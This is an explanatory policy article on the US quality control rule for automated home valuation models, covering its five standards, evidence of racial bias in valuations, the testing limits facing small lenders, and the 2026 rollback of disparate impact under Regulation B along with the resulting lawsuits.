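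Appraisal waivers are different, because Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac runs the model. Many commenters said lenders could not test those models, since the two companies treat their data and methods as proprietary. The agencies agreed that the companies should test the models themselves. The National Association of Realtors also asked that consumers receive any valuation behind a waiver, but the agencies said the request was outside the scope of the rule, so a borrower may never see the valuation that replaced an appraisal.

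### The quality control standards

Companies must adopt "policies, practices, procedures, and control systems" to ensure that their AVMs meet five standards. Congress wrote the first four. The rule lets each company choose its own controls, so the controls below are only examples.

The first standard is a high level of confidence in the estimates. A lender could compare an AVM's estimates with what the same homes later sold for, and order an appraisal whenever the reported margin of error is too wide. The comparison is fair only if the AVM did not use the asking price as an input. Otherwise, the AVM could appear accurate simply because its estimates were close to that price.

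The second is protection against data manipulation. A loan officer who adds 200 square feet to the example house's recorded floor area would raise its valuation by $24,000. To prevent this, a lender could take floor areas directly from public records, let only a few employees change them, and keep a log of every change.

Companies must also "seek to avoid" conflicts of interest. A loan officer on commission has a reason to run several AVMs and keep the highest estimate, so a lender could have staff who don't earn commission choose the AVM in advance. The final rule restored the words "seek to", which the 2023 proposal had left out by mistake. Without them, the duty would have been stricter than the one Congress wrote.

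The fourth standard requires random sample testing and reviews. For example, a lender could draw 100 AVM valuations at random each quarter and have an appraiser value the same homes. If the lender checked only valuations that borrowers had complained about, it would mostly find ones that were too low, since borrowers have little reason to complain about a high valuation that gets them a larger loan.

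The fifth standard requires controls designed to ensure that AVMs comply with nondiscrimination laws. The agencies added it under a clause in section 1125 that lets them account for any other factor they consider appropriate. Several commenters opposed the standard.

### Why the rule sets no numerical limits

The rule does not specify how accurate an AVM must be, or how many valuations a company must test and how often. The agencies reasoned that a small credit union and a national bank need different controls, and that detailed requirements would raise costs and soon become outdated as the technology changed. Most commenters agreed. The bank regulators had also issued guidance on AVMs in 2010, so many lenders already had controls.

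A minority of commenters wanted a more detailed rule. One said community banks might prefer clear and simple instructions, and another said borrowers deserve the same protection whether their lender is small or large. Others asked for standard confidence scores and reports but would let companies design their own procedures.

The agencies were probably right not to set a single limit on errors. A limit of 10%, for instance, would be easy to meet in a suburb of near-identical houses, but in a rural county with few sales it could push lenders back to slower and more expensive appraisals. The agencies could still have required every company to measure and report errors in the same way, without limiting their size, so that lenders and regulators could compare one AVM with another. They answered that uniformity "could interfere with the appropriate current and future use of AVMs", but did not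 explain how common reports would do so.

### The rule since October 2025

The rule took effect on 1 October 2025. The six agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce it against the companies they oversee. One commenter feared that borrowers would sue lenders too, because the CFPB had put its version in Regulation Z, which implements a law that allows private lawsuits. The CFPB answered that its authority for the rule came from the 1989 banking law instead.

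No amendment, repeal proposal or enforcement case appears to have followed by December 2026. The eCFR's *Quality control standards* shows that the credit union regulator's version was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026.

The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act became law on 11 July 2026 without President Trump's signature, according to House Financial Services Committee Democrats. It directs regulators to set common procedures for borrowers who challenge an appraisal and standards for second appraisals. It also orders a study of a public appraisal database. The Appraisal Institute's *Appraisal Provisions Included in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* (2026) lists no change to the AVM rule, so the Act appears to leave the rule intact.

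An executive order of 13 March 2026 could matter more. In it, Trump told all six agencies to consider expanding the use of "artificial intelligence valuation tools" and requiring fewer appraisals for low-risk loans (Federal Register, *Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, 2026). He also told the CFPB and the bank and credit union regulators to consider limiting fines to willful, knowing or reckless breaches of consumer financial law. The order does not mention the AVM rule, and Financial Services Perspectives (2026) notes that its immediate legal effect is limited because it only tells agencies to "consider" changes. If the agencies adopt the changes, lenders will probably value more homes by AVM, and the rule will cover more loans. The agencies could also remove the nondiscrimination standard through a new rulemaking, since they chose to add it, but only Congress can drop the other four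 standards.

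## Whether valuation models discriminate and whether lenders can tell

An AVM can disadvantage a neighbourhood if its estimates there are less precise, with more large errors in both directions, or if they are systematically too low.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose a lender compares an AVM's estimates with home sale prices in three neighbourhoods, and the errors in each neighbourhood follow a bell curve.

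| Neighbourhood | Average error | Standard deviation | More than 10% too low | More than 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashfield | None | 8 points | 11% of homes | 11% of homes |
| Birchwood | None | 12 points | 20% of homes | 20% of homes |
| Colton | 5% too low | 8 points | 27% of homes | 3% of homes |

In Birchwood the AVM is right on average, but buyers are almost twice as likely as those in Ashfield to get an estimate more than 10% below the price. The high estimates don't make up for this, because lenders normally lend against the lower of the price and the estimate. In Colton the estimates tend to be too low. A lender that measured only the size of the errors would rate Birchwood as worse, because the average error is 9.6% there and 7.6% in Colton, even though more buyers in Colton get a low estimate.

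A model can produce either pattern without using race as an input. Estimates scatter more where few homes sell or the houses are unusual, and they run low where many owners have made repairs that don't appear in public records. If buyers once avoided an area because of who lived there but no longer do, a model trained on the earlier prices will also undervalue its homes until newer sales outweigh the older ones.

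Limited data can also push estimates up. Smith, Harvey and colleagues explain in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) that valuations based on little information tend towards the local average, which overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones. They add that non-white Americans are more likely to own cheaper homes. A crude AVM may therefore overvalue those owners' homes more often than it undervalues them.

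### When the sale price is biased

Comparing estimates with sale prices cannot reveal bias in the prices themselves. Two identical houses might sell for $200,000 in a White neighbourhood and $160,000 in a Black neighbourhood because some buyers refuse to live in the Black neighbourhood. If an AVM estimated exactly those prices, the comparison would show no error for either house.

Researchers disagree about the size of this discount. A team at Brookings, a think tank, estimated that homes in Black neighbourhoods sell for 23% less than similar homes where few Black people live. Critics cut the figure to 16% by grouping neighbourhoods by income, and to 9% by also replacing almost all the control variables, according to Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods*. The Brookings team replied that the lower figures mainly came from discarding rich and poor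 neighbourhoods. That is a fair objection to applying the critics' figures widely, but leaving out neighbourhoods with no close counterpart is a normal way to compare like with like.

Even if the discount is due to discrimination, it isn't clear that an AVM should correct for it. The lender wants to know what it could sell the house for if the borrower defaulted, which is $160,000. If the AVM valued the house at $200,000, an owner who refinanced at 80% of that value would owe as much as the house could sell for. But an accurate AVM may help keep the discount in place, because a low estimate limits what the next buyer can borrow and therefore offer.

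### What researchers have found

In December 2020, researchers at the Urban Institute, a policy research organisation, found that AVM errors were larger relative to sale prices in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in majority-White ones. In *Why Automated Home Valuation Technology Errors Disproportionately Affect Majority-Black Neighborhoods*, Neal, Zhu and Young (2021) attributed the difference to consistently lower prices in the majority-Black areas. A $15,000 error is 5% of the price of a $300,000 home but 10% of the price of a $150,000 one. The percentage matters to borrowers because lenders set loans as a share of a home's value. But the finding is about the size of the errors, so it doesn't establish that AVMs undervalue homes in Black neighbourhoods.

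By contrast, Veros, a company that sells AVMs, reported no evidence of racial bias in its own model in 2022. It checked whether an area's racial composition was related to the number of homes that the AVM undervalued or overvalued by more than 15%, according to GlobeSt's *Veros claims no evidence of racial bias in its AVM* (2022). Veros also compared median errors, and the estimates for mainly Black, Hispanic and Asian areas were one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) or less and not statistically significant, according to National Mortgage News' *Two reports present very different pictures of appraisal bias*.

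The two studies may be compatible. Veros took into account the age of the housing, the number of rooms and the share of homes sold. If homes in Black neighbourhoods are older and sell less often, a comparison that adjusts for those differences could find no racial gap even though owners there get less reliable estimates. Veros also had a commercial interest in the answer, and its result is weak evidence about other companies' models.

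A much larger study comes from property taxation, where local officials estimate home values to set tax bills. Smith and colleagues used 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023, covering 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. They built models for each county, trained them on earlier sales and tested them on the most recent year. They measured accuracy by the average percentage error, and fairness by whether cheap homes came out too high relative to expensive ones. One of their fairness measures fits this line:

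log(estimate ÷ price) = β₀ + β₁ × log(price)

A fair model would have a β₁ of zero. If a model values a $100,000 home at $110,000 and a $400,000 home at $380,000, the ratio of estimate to price falls from 1.10 to 0.95, and β₁ is about −0.11.

Smith and colleagues found that adding more property features usually made the models more accurate, and that gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. They estimated that adding public census data would improve both in hundreds of counties. This suggests a lender may not have to give up accuracy to get a fairer AVM. But overestimates hurt taxpayers, whereas homebuyers suffer mostly from underestimates. The census data also covered neighbours' incomes, education and marital status. A lender that used such data in its AVM would be valuing a home partly by who lives nearby, which could itself lead to a discrimination claim.

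The usual alternative to an AVM is a human appraiser, and there is good evidence of racial gaps in appraisals. *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods*, a working paper by FHFA staff (Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues, 2024), found that appraisals below the contract price were at least 23% more likely in majority African American neighbourhoods than in similar ones with no African American residents. The analysis controlled for many of the appraisal's inputs and for the individual appraiser. If 10 in every 100 appraisals fell short in the comparison neighbourhoods, at least 12 would in the majority African American ones.

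An AVM that has no data on the owner cannot mark down one house on a street because its owner is Black. *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction* (2025) argues that accurate and fair models could reduce the number of loans that lenders deny after a low appraisal. This is plausible, but the appraisal study does not show it. Appraisers know the contract price and usually confirm it, whereas an unbiased AVM that ignores the contract price will produce a lower value about half the time. Researchers would have to run both methods on the same sales and compare how often each falls short by more than lenders will accept to find out whether borrowers would gain from a switch to AVMs.

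### The argument over the nondiscrimination standard

Several commenters wanted the agencies to drop the nondiscrimination standard from the 2024 rule. They pointed out that Congress had not asked for it and that lenders already had to obey nondiscrimination laws. Two said documented cases of AVM bias were uncommon, and one of them warned that regulating a speculative problem could discourage lenders from using a technology that might remove appraisers' personal prejudices.

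Critics also argued that lenders had no way to comply, because vendors keep their data and methods secret and a small bank or credit union lacks the bargaining power to see them and the staff to analyse them. One commenter predicted that community banks would go back to appraisals and lend less in rural areas, where AVMs can be cheaper. Some proposed a safe harbour for small lenders, or an exemption for loans of up to $400,000 that a lender keeps on its own books.

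Many commenters supported the standard, and some wanted more detail. One argued that lenders should test a model's results for disparate impact, because removing race from the model is not enough. This commenter wanted the rule to spell out the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact in ECOA and the Fair Housing Act, and also wanted guidance on "less discriminatory alternatives", meaning models that work as well but do less harm to a protected group. For example, if two AVMs were equally accurate overall but one undervalued homes in Black neighbourhoods by 4% and the other by 1%, a lender that searched for alternatives would find the second and use it. Other commenters asked the agencies to release loan-level appraisal data for testing AVMs, or called for an independent non-profit to test them for accuracy and racial bias.

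The agencies kept the standard and prescribed no tests. In the Federal Register notice, they told critics that discrimination law already applied to AVMs, but that a separate standard would make lenders more aware of that law and require them to adopt specific controls. They said a lender doesn't have to test an AVM itself if it has a sound way to judge the vendor's testing, but it should not rely solely on the vendor's assurances. They told those who wanted more detail that existing guidance was enough.

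The critics were right that the standard did not make any new kind of discrimination illegal. It can still be useful because it makes lenders look for problems before borrowers complain. The agencies' decision not to issue more guidance is harder to defend, because commenters on both sides had asked for it and some of the fair lending guidance the agencies cited dated from 1994 and 2009.

### What a small lender can test

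Suppose a credit union has 50 AVM valuations in mostly Black neighbourhoods and 50 in mostly White ones, and can compare each with a sale price. The errors in each group have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

√(10²/50 + 10²/50) = 2 percentage points

The credit union finds that valuations in the Black neighbourhoods are 3 points lower on average, relative to price. This gap is 1.5 standard errors, and it would have to be about 3.9 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 6.9 points, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one large enough to cost buyers thousands of dollars.

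If the true gap is 3 points, a test of this size will detect it only about a third of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the credit union would need about 175 valuations in each group. Many of its valuations may also be useless for the test, because refinances and home equity loans don't produce a sale price to compare with the AVM's estimate. The credit union could pay for appraisals to use instead, but those might have a racial bias of their own.

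The commenters who said small lenders could not do this testing alone were therefore right. A vendor with 50,000 valuations in each group would have a standard error of about 0.06 points and could easily detect a 3-point gap. The credit union could make this testing a condition of buying the AVM and ask for the average error by neighbourhood, its direction, and the prices or appraisals used for comparison. An independent tester that pooled many lenders' data could provide the same information without the vendor's conflict of interest.

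### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule, effective 21 July, that removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The rule deleted the references to the effects test and added that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026).

The rule also restricted special purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to reach groups that have had less access to credit, and narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying. According to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, the ban had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities, so narrowing it also affects advertising.

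Opponents of the new rule have filed two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the non-profit Rise Economy and two fair lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued in Washington, DC, on 27 May. They argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority, contradicted ECOA and broke rulemaking procedures, and they challenge the acting director's appointment, as Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) explains. They did not seek a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies while the case continues. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second lawsuit in federal court in Boston on 29 October.

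Both cases challenge the CFPB's reading of ECOA. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that act bans making a home "otherwise" unavailable because of race. ECOA has no such phrase, so the CFPB has the better textual argument. The plaintiffs can answer that Regulation B recognised the effects test for decades. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the Washington case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

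### What the standard still requires

The nondiscrimination standard refers to "applicable nondiscrimination laws", so its requirements change when those laws do. Under ECOA it still requires controls against disparate treatment. A lender would break that law if, because of race, it accepted AVM estimates in White neighbourhoods but ordered a second valuation in Black ones, or if it deliberately used a stand-in for race to lower valuations. A lender should therefore check a model's inputs and the rules its staff follow when they override an estimate.

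The Fair Housing Act still requires more than Regulation B. It applies to nearly every mortgage covered by the AVM rule, and the 2015 decision remains in force. HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate impact regulations in January but does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) notes that liability would survive through court precedent. A lender that stopped checking its AVMs for disparate impact because of the change to Regulation B would be making a mistake.

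A borrower would still find such a case hard to win. If an AVM produces lower values in Black neighbourhoods but matches sale prices closely everywhere, the lender could justify it as the best available estimate of what each home would sell for. The borrower would have a better chance with evidence of an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap. If property tax models are any guide, such alternatives may exist.

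Losing disparate impact claims under ECOA matters more for characteristics the Fair Housing Act does not cover, including age and marital status. If older owners tend to have improvements missing from public records, an AVM may undervalue their homes. Under the revised Regulation B, those owners could not bring a disparate impact claim under federal credit law.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. HUD gives priority to intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, which can enforce the AVM rule against some lenders, ended its disparate impact enforcement in August 2026. That leaves private lawsuits and state enforcement. According to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State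 Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued on 17 September that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections, including in housing and lending.

New Jersey has gone furthest in the opposite direction from Washington. In December 2025 it adopted a disparate impact rule that covers home lending, and state officials have said its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on 3 September 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the association's claim that the rule makes lenders prove no less discriminatory option existed. The association also argues that the surest way to avoid liability is to make race-conscious decisions, which federal law forbids.

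For AVMs, that argument is strong against a lender raising every estimate in Black neighbourhoods by 3%, which would treat borrowers differently because of race. It is weaker against a lender choosing the fairer of two race-blind models, since the same formula then applies to every home.

It is unclear whether a breach of New Jersey's rule would also breach the federal AVM standard. The standard's wording is broad enough to include state law, but the agencies discussed only federal statutes when explaining it. Lenders in New Jersey must follow the state's rule either way, unless a court blocks it.
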